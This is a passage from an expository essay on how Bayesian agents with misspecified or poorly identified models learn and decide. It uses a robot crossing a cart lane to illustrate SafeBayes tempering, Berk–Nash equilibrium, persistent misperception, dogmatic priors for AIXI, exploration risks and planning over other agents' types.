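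It also becomes very confident. If 200 of the first 1,000 carts are fast and the prior is a smooth curve below the cap, 99% of the posterior lies between 0.0146 and 0.015. Yet a share of 0.015 predicts only about 15 fast carts in 1,000. Every model in the class has failed badly, but the posterior does not show it because Bayes' rule only compares the models with one another. A failure they all share lowers every likelihood, and dividing by P(data) cancels it out. A robot that checks its predictions can still detect the failure from P(data).

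The harm depends on where the prior's cap lies. With a cap of 0.05, the posterior would settle on 0.05, a quarter of the true value. Crossing would then look worth only 5, so the robot would wait. The prior would still exclude the truth completely, but once the robot had seen a few fast carts, this would no longer make its decisions worse.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, describes a subtler kind of overconfidence that can occur even when the estimate is converging to the right value. In large samples, the posterior's width reflects how precise the estimate would be if the model were true, which may be quite different from its actual precision.

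Carts that travel in convoys would have this effect. Suppose every ten carts share the same speed, but an uncapped robot treats all carts as independent. Its estimate still approaches 0.2. After 1,000 carts, however, it has seen only 100 independent speeds, so the typical error of its estimate is about 0.04. Its posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.013, which makes the robot roughly three times too confident.

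### When mixing bad models beats the best one

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) show experimentally that a Bayesian with a wrong model can fail to end up near the best-fitting member of the model class, or take extremely long to get there, even in a very ordinary problem. This contradicts what they call folk wisdom, that the Bayesian will at least end up near that member.

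In one experiment, polynomials of degree 0 to 50 were fitted to simulated data, and every candidate model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The true curve was a flat line at zero, but the noise was uneven. About half of the points had some noise, and the other half lay exactly at (0, 0). The flat line was among the candidates, was the best fit, and had substantial prior weight. Yet after 100 points the Bayesian average was a wiggly curve that predicted badly, even though the noiseless points lay exactly on the true curve. With even noise, the same method worked very well.

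A Bayesian predicts with a weighted average of models, and this mixture can predict better than any single model in it. Here the mixture of wiggly curves had little variance at zero and more elsewhere, which matched the uneven noise better than any single constant-noise model did. The mixture therefore had an excellent log-likelihood, and the posterior kept its weight on curves that were individually poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. In a related run, the mixture's log-likelihood exceeded that of the best single model by more than 30 nats after about 90 observations. If the model and prior had been right, the probability of this would have been below e⁻³⁰.

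Standard Bayes recovered with enough data, but it took longer when the class included more complex models. Grünwald and van Ommen infer from this pattern that standard Bayes would never recover with an infinite class, though they say they have not proved this.

The capped robot doesn't have this problem. Its models' predictions for the next cart are all at or below 0.015, so their average is too, and the mixture can't make a prediction that no single model in the class can make. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification benign in such cases. The term refers only to whether the posterior finds the best fit, which it does here, even though the robot keeps having collisions.

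Their remedy is to *temper* the likelihood, which means raising it to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

P_η(m | data) ∝ P(data | m)^η × P(m)

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the robot never learns. Values in between give each observation less weight than Bayes' rule does. For the convoys, η = 0.1 is exactly right, because it makes ten carts with one shared speed count as a single observation. But if the carts' colours varied independently within a convoy, η = 0.1 would discard nine tenths of the evidence about colour. Jewson notes that, in general, no single exponent corrects the uncertainty about all parameters at once.

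The right η depends on the unknown truth, so Grünwald and van Ommen choose it from the data with a procedure called SafeBayes. For each exponent in a range, SafeBayes goes through the data in order and adds up the expected log-loss of predicting the next observation with one model drawn at random from the current posterior. It then selects the exponent with the lowest total. It scores single draws because scoring the mixture would favour the exponents at which hypercompression occurs. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiments, it did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when the model was right.

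Tempering slows a planner's learning. At η = 0.4, the robot that gave the truth a weight of one in a million would need about 64 carts to change its plan, compared with 26 under ordinary updating, and it would have more than twice as many collisions. Tempering does not change the capped robot's final belief, which still settles on 0.015 at any η above zero.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe other limits of the method in their paper's supplementary material. The method does not help when the prior puts too little weight near the best fit. The selected η depends on the order of the data, even if that order is meaningless. The existing proof that SafeBayes works assumes bounded likelihood ratios and uses an average of all the posteriors so far instead of the latest one. Grünwald and van Ommen suggest that an η well below 1 can serve as a warning that the model needs changing, which seems useful.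 But the capped robot would get no such warning, because it reaches 0.015 fastest with η = 1.

### A good fit and a good decision

Whether a best-fitting wrong model is good enough depends on what the decision needs from it. Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, gives an example in which one part of the model comes out right and another stays wrong. The state follows an autoregressive process, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the last one plus noise:

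next state = ρ × current state + noise

The true noise comes with equal probability from one of two normal distributions, which have different means, μ₁ and μ₂, and the same variance, σ². The agent's models instead use a single normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², so no value of ρ makes the agent's model correct. Ghosh shows that if μ₁ and μ₂ sum to zero, the agent still learns the correct ρ from any prior over the models, though it never learns the shape of the noise. Kleijn and van der Vaart similarly prove that, under certain conditions, a curve-fitting method that assumes normal errors can still find the right curve when the errors are not normal.

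How much harm such a model does depends on the decision. If the agent steers the state towards a target and its penalty grows with the square of the deviation, the best action depends only on the expected next state. The agent predicts that correctly, so its wrong noise model does no harm. But suppose it must decide whether to stand within 3 units of the current expected path, with σ = 1, μ₁ = 2 and μ₂ = −2. The agent puts the chance of a deviation larger than 3 at 0.27%, while the true chance is about 16%, nearly sixty times as high. If the agent could also fit the variance, it would arrive at 5 instead of 1 and put the chance at 18%, which is close enough for most purposes. A modest extension of the model class would therefore remove most of this error, but someone would have to know which extension was needed.

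The fit can also favour the more dangerous of two wrong models, because KL divergence weights each kind of error by how often it shows up in the data, whatever its cost. Suppose that 3% of carts are fast and half are red, and that colour has nothing to do with speed. The robot has two models:

| | Share of fast carts | Share of red carts | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |
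| Model A | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.013 |
| Model B | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.020 |

Model B is right about speed, which is all that matters for crossing, and a robot planning with it would wait. Model A underestimates the danger by a factor of three, so a robot planning with it would cross. But A fits the observations better, because B's error about colour affects every cart. After 1,000 carts the odds in favour of A are typically about 1,400 to 1, and the robot crosses. A learned model of a street scene could likewise gain accuracy about irrelevant details at the expense of accuracy about danger, on a much larger scale, since most of what it has to predict has no bearing on safety.

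Rare events can still count. As Jewson points out, the log-likelihood penalty for an event grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero. If model A put the share of fast carts at 0.0001, its divergence would be 0.14, much higher than B's. The KL criterion therefore works fairly well against models that treat a recurring danger as nearly impossible. It works much less well against models that put the danger's probability a few times too low, and when a decision is near its threshold, that error may be enough to cause the harm.

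Statisticians often regard this sensitivity to surprising observations as a fault. Jewson reviews several alternatives to KL divergence that limit how much a single outlier can move the estimate. These alternatives make sense when outliers are recording errors. But in the crossing example the outliers are the fast carts, and discounting them could make the robot slower to recognise the danger.

Another option is to replace the likelihood with a measure of the loss a decision causes. This gives a *Gibbs posterior*, in which each candidate's weight is its prior weight multiplied by e^(−η × total loss). The candidates need not be models of the world. In the speed-seen version, the robot could weight just two policies, "always cross" and "always wait", and work out after each cart what each policy would have earned. Waiting earns 18 more per cart on average than crossing, so "always wait" would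 soon have nearly all the weight, and no cap on p would prevent this.

The method has its own drawbacks. Doubling every loss leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the posterior more concentrated, so someone has to calibrate the scale of the losses, as Jewson notes. Learning for one purpose may also be of little use for another. Grünwald and van Ommen give the example of predicting a quantity under squared error, where the best prediction is the mean, and under absolute error, where it is the median. They see no clear way to set up a single Gibbs posterior that finds both. The robot has the same difficulty if the payoffs change. If it knew the share of fast carts, it could calculate a new threshold, but if it has kept only a pair of weights on crossing and waiting, it has to start again.

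## When the agent's own choices hide its error

In the speed-hidden version of the crossing example, the robot learns a cart's speed only by crossing. Its belief about p, the share of fast carts, determines its action, the action determines what it observes, and the observations determine its next belief. A wrong belief can therefore keep the robot from crossing and getting the data that would correct the belief.

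### Why pessimism outlasts optimism

A pessimistic robot with a Beta(5, 95) prior starts with a mean estimate of 0.05 for the chance that a cart is fast. Crossing looks worth 5 and waiting is worth 8, so the robot waits. If only one cart in 1,000 is fast, crossing is actually worth 9.9, and the robot loses 1.9 per cart. This loss continues forever because the robot observes nothing while it waits. To lower its estimate enough to cross, it would need to see 151 safe crossings in a row, which would bring the estimate to 5/251, just below the threshold of 0.02. Under its prior, such a run has less than a 1% chance.

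A robot that values information could cross as an experiment, but by its own estimate it would gain too little unless it gave future payoffs nearly full weight. Its prior gives only about a 5% chance that p is below 0.02, and knowing p exactly would raise its expected payoff by 0.02 per cart. The first crossing would lower its payoff by 3. Even if one crossing revealed p exactly, the experiment would be worthwhile only if the robot's discount factor were above about 0.993.

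An optimistic robot does correct its behavior. With the Beta(1, 99) prior and a true share of 0.2, it stops crossing after two collisions, just as it does in the version where it observes speed. Its estimate then stays far too low because it no longer collects data, but this is harmless here because waiting is the right action.

A robot that starts with the right estimate can get stuck in the same way. If p really is 0.01, crossing is better than waiting by 1 per cart. But there is a 9% chance that at least two of the first 49 carts are fast, and the robot then waits for ever because its estimate stays too pessimistic. Excessive optimism can't become permanent in this way, because the robot keeps crossing and eventually meets enough fast carts to correct its estimate.

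*Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) shows a similar asymmetry in a model of agents who learn about their own ability and try harder when they are more confident. If effort reliably improves results, these agents lose overconfidence faster than underconfidence and end up underconfident on average. The 2021 version of the paper shows that they instead end up overconfident on average if effort makes results variable enough.

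Experience usually corrects optimistic agents, but there are two exceptions. One is an agent whose prior excludes the truth. The robot whose designer capped p at 0.015 has such a prior, so it keeps crossing forever.

An agent may also fail to learn of its error because its first mistake destroys it. Suppose the chance of a collision on each crossing, p, is 0.2, and a collision destroys the robot. On average the robot crosses safely four times before the collision, and each safe crossing lowers its estimate of the danger, so it is most confident just before it collides. If 1,000 such robots each attempt five crossings, about 330 survive, and all of them believe that crossing is safer than they did at the start.

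### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Economists describe the resting points of this loop with a concept that Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced for agents whose models may all be wrong. For a single agent who faces the same decision repeatedly, an action x and a belief μ form a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if

- x has the highest expected payoff under μ, and
- μ gives weight only to models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, on the data that x produces.

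In a game, every player must satisfy both conditions. Nash equilibrium is a special case in which the players' models are correctly specified. The crossing robot has the following equilibria in the speed-hidden version:

| Model class | True p | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| All values of p | 0.001 | Cross, believing 0.001; or wait, with any belief whose mean is at least 0.02 |
| All values of p | 0.2 | Wait, with any belief whose mean is at least 0.02 |
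| Values up to 0.015 | 0.2 | Cross, believing 0.015 |

The pessimistic robot in the first row has an identification failure, while the capped robot's problem in the last row is exclusion. In both cases, the agent's belief fits its observations as well as any model in its class does.

For Markov decision processes, Esponda and Pouzo add a third component, because an action also affects which states the agent will visit. Let f(s, a) be the long-run frequency of each state-action pair. A policy σ and frequencies f form an equilibrium if some belief μ satisfies three conditions:

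- σ is optimal for the average of the models' dynamics, weighted by μ;
- μ gives weight only to models that minimise Σ f(s, a) × KL(P(· | s, a) ‖ P_θ(· | s, a)), where P is the true dynamics and P_θ is the model's;
- f reproduces itself when the agent follows σ under the true dynamics.

One example is a worker looking for a job. In bad times, layoffs are more common and job offers are rarer. The worker knows the average risk of a layoff but wrongly assumes that the chance of an offer, θ, is always the same.

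Suppose, for example, that good and bad periods are equally likely and independent of one another. In a good period, 2% of workers lose their jobs and 60% of those out of work get an offer. In a bad period, 18% lose their jobs and 20% of those out of work get an offer. The average chance of an offer is 40%. But someone who has just lost a job probably lost it in a bad period, so their chance of an immediate offer is only 24%.

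The worker sees whether offers arrive only while out of work, so the best-fitting θ lies between 0.24 and 0.40, depending on how choosy the worker is. A worker who turns down many offers spends more time out of work by choice, and those periods give an unbiased view of the market, while one who takes almost any offer mostly sees the market just after a layoff.

If wages are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the equilibrium estimate is about 0.365, and the worker accepts any wage above 0.394. A worker who knew the true dynamics would accept only wages above 0.418. The estimate exactly matches the frequency of offers that the worker sees, so comparing the two would not reveal the mistake.

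Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions, and that if an impatient Bayesian agent's behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium. Patient agents are harder to analyse, because the definition of equilibrium treats the belief as fixed, while a real learner expects its belief to change. In their example, an agent chooses between a safe investment that pays 2/3 at once and an option that costs 1/3 now and allows a bet next period. The bet pays either 3 or nothing, and the agent considers both equally likely. If it ignores learning, it values the bet at 1.5 and prefers the option. But exercising the option reveals that the bet will pay nothing, whichever way the uncertainty resolves, so an agent that foresees this takes the safe investment. A planner that holds its belief fixed while it looks ahead can therefore overrate a plan even when its model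 class contains the truth.

### When learning makes things worse

The pessimistic robot learns nothing, but an agent can also learn steadily in the wrong direction. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies someone who overrates their own ability while trying to learn about an outside factor that affects the best action. In one example, an overconfident manager blames disappointing output on the team.

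An advertising problem from Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, makes the mechanism easy to calculate. A firm spends x on advertising, and its sales are

y = α + βx + noise

Here α is the firm's baseline and β is the return to advertising. The cost is x²/2, so the best choice is x = β. Suppose α and β are both 10, but the firm is certain that α is 34.

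The firm starts with the correct β and spends 10. It expects sales of 134 but gets 110. Since it never doubts its baseline, it attributes the whole shortfall to advertising and lowers its estimate of β to (110 − 34)/10 = 7.6. It then spends 7.6 and sells 86, again less than it expected, so it lowers the estimate to 6.8. (This assumes that the firm keeps each level of spending long enough for the noise to average out, and then uses only the latest data.) The estimate settles at β = 6, where the firm expects sales of 70 and gets 70.

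The agent's profit has fallen from 60 to 52. If it had ignored the data, it would have kept spending the right amount. Heidhues and colleagues describe the same spiral, in which the agent becomes too pessimistic about the outside factor even if it was right at first, changes its behaviour, gets worse results and becomes more pessimistic still.

An equal error in the opposite direction does less damage. If the firm puts its baseline at −14, it raises its estimate of β to 12.4, then lowers it to 11.9, and settles at 12 with a profit of 58. Higher spending increases sales relative to the error in the baseline, so each correction partly undoes the previous one. Heidhues and colleagues likewise find that an underconfident agent's misdirected learning is self-limiting and not very harmful.

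The theory has some laboratory support. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that overconfident participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs about the outside factor. It also reports that letting a biased person experiment and gather new information was ineffective and sometimes counterproductive.

### A correct model and a wrong conclusion

Kaji and colleagues show that an agent can get stuck in much the same place as the firm even if it doesn't refuse to question its baseline. Their agent knows that sales follow the equation above, has a normal prior that allows every value of α and β, and updates its beliefs about both by Bayes' rule. The noise is normal with known variance, and the true α and β never change.

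The equation has two unknowns, the baseline and the return, and data from a single level of spending determine only their combined effect on sales. At x = 6, a baseline of 34 and a return of 6 predict sales of 70, but so do the true values of 10 and 10. Telling the two pairs apart requires data from other values of x, which the agent gets only if it changes its spending.

Kaji and colleagues' main theorem requires two conditions. First, when the agent is nearly certain, its choice of x must change smoothly with its posterior. Second, its rule for choosing x must satisfy *transversality*. Suppose the agent revises its estimate of the slope β and adjusts the intercept α so that its prediction at the current x stays the same. Data gathered at the current x would fit the old and new beliefs equally well, but transversality means that the agent would choose a different x under the new belief.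 The advertiser meets this condition because its spending depends only on its estimate of β.

For all true pairs (α, β) that meet these conditions, except a set of zero area, the agent fails to learn the true slope with probability one. For the myopic advertiser, who maximises only the current period's payoff, the conditions cover nearly every case, and a separate argument handles cases in which the best spending is outside the allowed range.

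One might expect a responsive rule to produce plenty of variation. To see why it does not, let D be the gap between the next x and the average of past ones, and let V be the precision of the slope estimate, meaning one divided by its variance. In large samples, each observation adds about D² to V. For a rule that depends only on the slope estimate, the gap itself changes approximately as

next D ≈ (1 + c × noise / V) × D

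where c measures how strongly the rule responds to the estimate. The multiplier averages one, but repeated multiplication by a random number that averages one usually shrinks a quantity. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75%. A smaller gap yields less information, so the next belief changes less and so does the next action. The gaps shrink so quickly that the sum of their squares stays finite, and V stops growing before the agent has learned the slope.

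Kaji and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 simulated advertisers. All had the same prior, centred on the truth, and differed only in the random noise in their sales. After 5,000 periods, when their estimates had practically stopped moving, 56% overrated their baseline and underrated advertising, while 44% did the reverse.

With probability one, the final estimate is not exactly right, but the theorem gives no minimum size for the error. The agent also never becomes certain of the slope. Its posterior keeps some spread, which is the right size when averaged over the prior. The agent may therefore be only slightly wrong, and it can honestly report that it is still uncertain.

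A second theorem is more worrying for safety. If the prior is concentrated enough near a wrong equilibrium, such as a baseline of 34 and a return of 6, the posterior stays near it with probability arbitrarily close to one. The agent can then remain confident and badly wrong, even though its prior gives some weight to the truth.

The transversality condition matters for the result. A rule that always picks the action predicted to hit a target violates it, because a revision that doesn't change the prediction doesn't change the action either. For one such rule, Kaji and colleagues show that the agent learns the truth with probability close to one from suitable priors, because its small adjustments shrink too slowly for learning to stop.

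### Planning ahead does not restore learning

The myopic advertiser never experiments on purpose. In the companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) study agents that consider the value of future information when they choose. Both theorems still hold, under similar regularity conditions, for every discount factor below one.

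When the agent is already fairly confident, a small departure from the action that looks best loses little reward but also provides little information. Both the lost reward and the information are proportional to the square of the departure. With a fixed discount factor, further experiments eventually stop being worthwhile, and the agent's actions then vary too little for learning. As a corollary, in the cases the theorem covers, any policy with a positive chance of fully learning the truth is suboptimal by the agent's own discounted objective.

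The proofs needed a new method because the best policy for a forward-looking agent may jump between actions. Kaji and colleagues show that this policy still stays close to a smooth rule wherever this matters for the result.

They also ran simulations with a true slope of 1. Agents whose priors had a mean slope of 0.5 ended with a median estimate of 0.53 after 1,000 periods, and agents that started at 1.5 ended at 1.36. These agents had a discount factor of 0.6, so they gave little weight to the distant future. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how large the error would be for a patient planner.

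The conclusion changes if only the long-run average payoff matters, because an agent can then experiment indefinitely without lowering that average, provided that its total loss grows more slowly than time. Kaji and colleagues use this to explain why their result does not conflict with the well-known guarantees for methods such as Thompson sampling, which researchers usually judge by how total loss grows.

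Both papers assume a stable linear relationship, normal noise and no other strategic agents. They also assume the agent learns only from the results of its own actions. Kaji and colleagues acknowledge that outside data or variation the agent does not control could change the conclusion.

### Behaviour that never settles

An equilibrium describes where behaviour could settle, but an agent with a wrong model may keep switching between choices. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a monopolist who does not realise that a sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely. For some demand patterns, charging either the high or the low price for a long time makes the other look better. The only equilibrium that is robust to occasional experiments is a mixture of the two prices.

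The number of available actions can affect whether the share of time an agent spends on each one settles. In *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, Li and Oikonomou (2024) study a worker who repeatedly chooses how to act under a fixed contract. They prove that with two actions and no exact ties between the worker's models, these shares converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. With three or more actions, they give an example where the shares never converge. They also show that, under a standard conjecture about computational difficulty, no polynomial-time method can find even an approximate equilibrium in every such problem. A designer therefore cannot always predict an agent's long-run behaviour by calculating its equilibrium.

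Li and Oikonomou show that even small errors in the worker's model can greatly reduce the employer's earnings. For any limit on the error, however small, there is a case in which the worker's best model stays within that limit for every action, yet the employer would earn at least 1.81 times as much if the worker's model were exactly right.

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) shows that switching can continue forever even when the model class contains the truth, although the set of true parameters for which this happens has zero prior probability. This can happen because Bayes' rule can still favour some parameter values when many fit the data equally well, and which ones it favours can depend on the agent's actions. The waiting robot does not show this feature of identification failure.

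Jin's example is a worker with an unsuccessful career. The data fit equally well if the worker has no ability, whatever the circumstances, or if the worker has ability but the circumstances cancel it out exactly. The second explanation needs two coincidences and the first needs only one, so the posterior concentrates on the first as data accumulate, even if the second is true.

### Dogmatic priors

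In these examples the agent's prior is wrong by a limited amount. Leike and Hutter asked how badly a wrong prior can affect AIXI, a theoretical agent with almost unlimited reasoning power. AIXI gives some prior weight to every computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Even this large model class does not guarantee that AIXI will discover its mistakes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that researchers had conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in any computable environment, and that this turned out to be false.

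The counterexample is the *dogmatic prior* from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). Such a prior exists for any computable policy, however bad. It gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation, an outcome Leike and Hutter call "hell". It spreads the rest of its weight over all other environments, so it excludes none of them.

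While the agent follows the policy, the environment with hell makes exactly the same predictions as the rest of the prior combined, so no observation can change its weight. Suppose that weight is 99% and total future reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent then expects at most 0.01 from deviating, so it will keep to the policy as long as it expects more than that from following it. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that the agent deviates only if it expects very little from the policy and so has little to lose.

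Nobody would choose this artificial prior on purpose, but it shows that an agent with a huge model class and perfect reasoning may still never test its false belief that an action is harmful. The pessimistic robot is a mild version of the same case, because it can never learn that crossing is safe by waiting.

### The price of exploring

The usual reply is that agents should explore by sometimes taking actions that look worse in order to learn about them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that adding Thompson sampling can alleviate AIXI's problem. The method acts on a random draw from the posterior, so the agent will occasionally draw an environment without hell and deviate, and it will then discover its error if its fear was false.

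Exploration would also correct the pessimistic robot's belief. If p is 0.001, the 151 crossings it needs carry a 14% chance of at least one collision, and crossing earns a higher average reward than waiting even during exploration. But the robot does not know that p is this low. If p is 0.05, as its prior suggests, each exploratory crossing loses an average of 3.

Whether that loss is acceptable depends on whether the agent can recover. Suppose again that a collision destroys the robot, which then earns nothing more, and that p is 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.99, always crossing is worth about 901 and always waiting is worth 800. With a discount factor of 0.999, crossing is worth about 4,950 and waiting is worth 8,000. A more patient agent has more reason to explore when mistakes are reversible, because it has longer to use what it learns, but it can have more reason to be cautious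 when they are irreversible, because it has more to lose.

Guarantees about exploration often depend on assuming that this problem does not arise. For instance, Esponda and Pouzo define a stricter equilibrium that survives small random experiments. To prove that one exists, they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. This assumption fails for a robot that can be destroyed, because it cannot leave that state.

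Random exploration also takes the same risks whether the agent's fear is justified or false. An agent with a dogmatic prior and an agent that really does face hell have the same observations until one of them deviates, and deviating is safe only for the agent with the dogmatic prior. Exploration doesn't help the capped robot either, because it already crosses every time.

A safer option is to collect data without taking the dangerous action. A sensor beside the lane would turn the speed-hidden version into the speed-seen version, and the pessimistic robot could then learn that fast carts are rare without crossing. This works only if the carts behave the same way whether or not a robot is in the lane. If drivers slow down or speed up when they see a robot, watching the lane without one in it cannot show how they would respond.

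## Wrong models of other agents

Suppose every cart in the crossing example now has a human driver and travels at 3 m/s, so it will hit a crossing robot unless the driver brakes. If the robot drives straight into the lane, 99.5% of drivers brake. If it waits, or edges forward and then hesitates, drivers assume it is giving way and don't brake. The reward for crossing is 10 if the driver brakes and −90 otherwise, and waiting is worth 8 on average, so the robot should cross if the probability of braking is above 0.98. Driving straight in is worth 9.5 on average.

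Suppose the robot's model uses the same probability of braking whether the robot waits or crosses. With a uniform prior, the estimate starts at 0.5, the expected value of crossing is −40, and the robot waits. After 1,000 carts have passed without braking, the estimate is 1/1,002 and the expected value of crossing is about −89.9. The best-fitting model, in which drivers never brake, assigns probability 1 to everything the robot has seen. Waiting left the robot's belief unchanged in the earlier speed-hidden version, but here it strengthens a false belief, because the robot treats drivers who had no reason to brake as evidence of how drivers would behave if it crossed.

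A better model has a separate probability for each of the robot's actions. The robot then correctly learns nothing about driving straight in from waiting. But if it starts with a uniform prior for driving straight in too, it needs 49 crossings without a collision before its estimate passes 0.98, and there is a 22% chance of at least one collision during those crossings.

Drivers carry on when the robot hesitates, so edging forward is a poor test of whether they would yield if it crossed, even though it seems safer. If the robot counts these tests as attempts to cross, 20 of them will lower its estimate of the chance that a driver yields to 1/22, or about 5%.

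The same mistake can also make a dangerous action look safe. A robot that has always driven straight into the lane will have seen nearly every driver brake. If a software update then makes it pause with its front wheels in the lane, a model fit to the old data will wrongly predict that drivers will still brake.

Drivers can learn as well. If robots always give way, drivers may stop watching for them, and the robots' belief that drivers never brake could become true.

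### The frozen robot

A robot that ignores how people react can come to a halt in a crowd. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) considers robots that predict each pedestrian's path separately and then look for a route that avoids everyone. The predictions become less certain the further ahead they extend, and in a dense crowd the pedestrians' possible positions soon cover all the space in front of the robot. Every route then looks unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though people routinely get through such crowds.

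Trautman and Krause argued that more precise predictions would not solve the problem. For example, two people might walk towards a 70 cm wide robot with 60 cm between them. Based on a perfect forecast of where they would walk if the robot were absent, the gap would be too narrow. But each person actually moves over by 10 cm, so the robot fits through. Trautman and Krause therefore used a joint model, in which each path depends on all the others, including the robot's.

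A joint model creates the opposite risk, since a robot that expects people to make room may drive at someone who is looking at a phone. In the lane, if a robot expects 99.5% of drivers to brake but only 90% do, it will cross and lose 8 per cart on average.

### Planning over types

A planner can model agents that react by listing the complete behaviours they might have. Each behaviour is called a *type*. It is a policy that gives the probability of the other agent's next action after any history, including the planner's own past actions. For example, "brakes if the robot drives straight in" is one type, and "never brakes" is another. The idea goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced types in the 1960s to analyse games in which players lack information about each other.

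The planner starts with a prior over the types and updates it by Bayes' rule. The likelihood of a type is the product of the probabilities it gave to the actions the other agent took. Harsanyi–Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) then looks a fixed number of steps ahead and picks the action with the highest expected payoff, averaged over the types. It keeps the posterior fixed while it looks ahead, so it gives no value to information an action might reveal. If the crossing robot used HBA and started with even odds on the two types, it would wait for every cart and never find out which type was right.

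*An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019) tested whether the prior over types matters, given that a few observations can change it completely. It used 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. Each player ranked the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4, and these ranks were the payoffs. HBA had a list of ten types that always included the true one, and the experiment compared ten ways of setting the prior.

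HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within twenty. Yet the prior significantly affected its long-run payoffs, even in games of 10,000 rounds. Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors led to different opening moves, which changed how the other player behaved from then on. One of their types, for instance, cooperates on a planned sequence of actions until the planner deviates from it once, and then plays defensively forever. A planner that deviates in the first round may not identify this type until the fourth, after the other player has already switched to defensive play.

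Looking further ahead reduced the effect of the prior in some games, because the planner could work out how to recover from a bad start, but increased it in others. A short-sighted planner may open the same way under every prior, while one that looks a little further ahead takes differences between the types into account when choosing its actions.

Some priors did consistently better than a uniform one. The "utility" prior, which favours types against which the planner could get high payoffs if it knew them, raised the planner's own payoffs. Concentrating the weight does not by itself explain the gain, because a prior that put nearly all its weight on a random half of the types had no consistent effect. The researchers compare the result to optimism, since the planner starts by assuming it has met a promising partner and corrects itself if it hasn't.

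The utility prior seems poorly suited to safety. It makes each type's weight proportional to the tenth power of the payoff the planner could earn if it knew it faced that type. The crossing robot could earn 10 from drivers who brake and 8 from drivers who don't, so the braking type would get a weight of about 0.90. The calculation leaves out the cost of a collision, because a robot that knew the driver's type would never have one. Another tested method does count the loss from planning for the wrong type, and looks for the prior that minimizes the worst expected loss. For the crossing robot, it would give the braking type a weight of only 0.02.

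### Lists that leave out the true type

In *E-HBA* (2019), Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy used the same 78 games to test what happens when the true type is missing from HBA's list. HBA now had five types and played 5,000 rounds. It did better than every other algorithm in the comparison when the list included the true type. When the true type was missing, HBA often ended up playing at random, because the other player eventually took an action that had zero probability under every type, and Bayes' rule could no longer update HBA's beliefs.

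The damage was smaller when the list included a type that behaved much like the true one. A hybrid algorithm relied on the types only to the extent that their past predictions had been accurate, and otherwise on the payoffs that different strategies had earned. When the true type was missing, the hybrid did substantially better than HBA, and in most cases about as well as algorithms that used no types.

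A type's error rate is a poor guide to how much harm it does. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives an example in which the other agent alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the planner has to match it once. The planner considers two wrong types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" for the second move, so the planner succeeds by then at the latest.

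If the planner's only type alternates but starts with right, the planner picks the opposite of the other agent's action every time and never succeeds, though it always expects to. Its posterior cannot change because the list has only one type. Albrecht and colleagues call such lists critical, and suggest including a type that learns the other agent's behaviour from data. This would end the cycle here, since any standard learning method would soon learn the alternation.

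Planning over types can also fail when the observed behavior fits more than one type. Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, gives an example based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer has watched the responder reject every offer below 20% in earlier games. The responder may dislike unfair offers, or may want a reputation for refusing them. Only the combined strength of the two motives affects these decisions, so the proposer can't infer from them how strong each motive is.

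The proposer considers two models of the responder's 20% acceptance threshold. In the true model, unfairness accounts for 15 percentage points and reputation for 5. In the false one, these figures are reversed. Both models fit any number of past games equally well. But the next game is a one-off in which reputation doesn't matter, so the responder will accept any offer above 15%, while the false model predicts that it will accept any offer above 5%.

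If the proposer gives the false model a weight of 0.9, offering just over 5% looks worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the sum, while a safe offer of just over 15% is worth 0.85. So the proposer makes the low offer, the responder rejects it, and both get nothing. Clifton is concerned with the same error in conflicts where one side wrongly thinks the other is bluffing.

### A grain of truth

The other agent may also be a Bayesian planner, with beliefs about the first planner that change as they interact. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied two or more such players who repeat the same game forever. The players see each other's past actions, know their own payoffs and always choose what is best under their current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players' forecasts of future play become accurate if each player's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies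 the others actually use. Their play also comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy.

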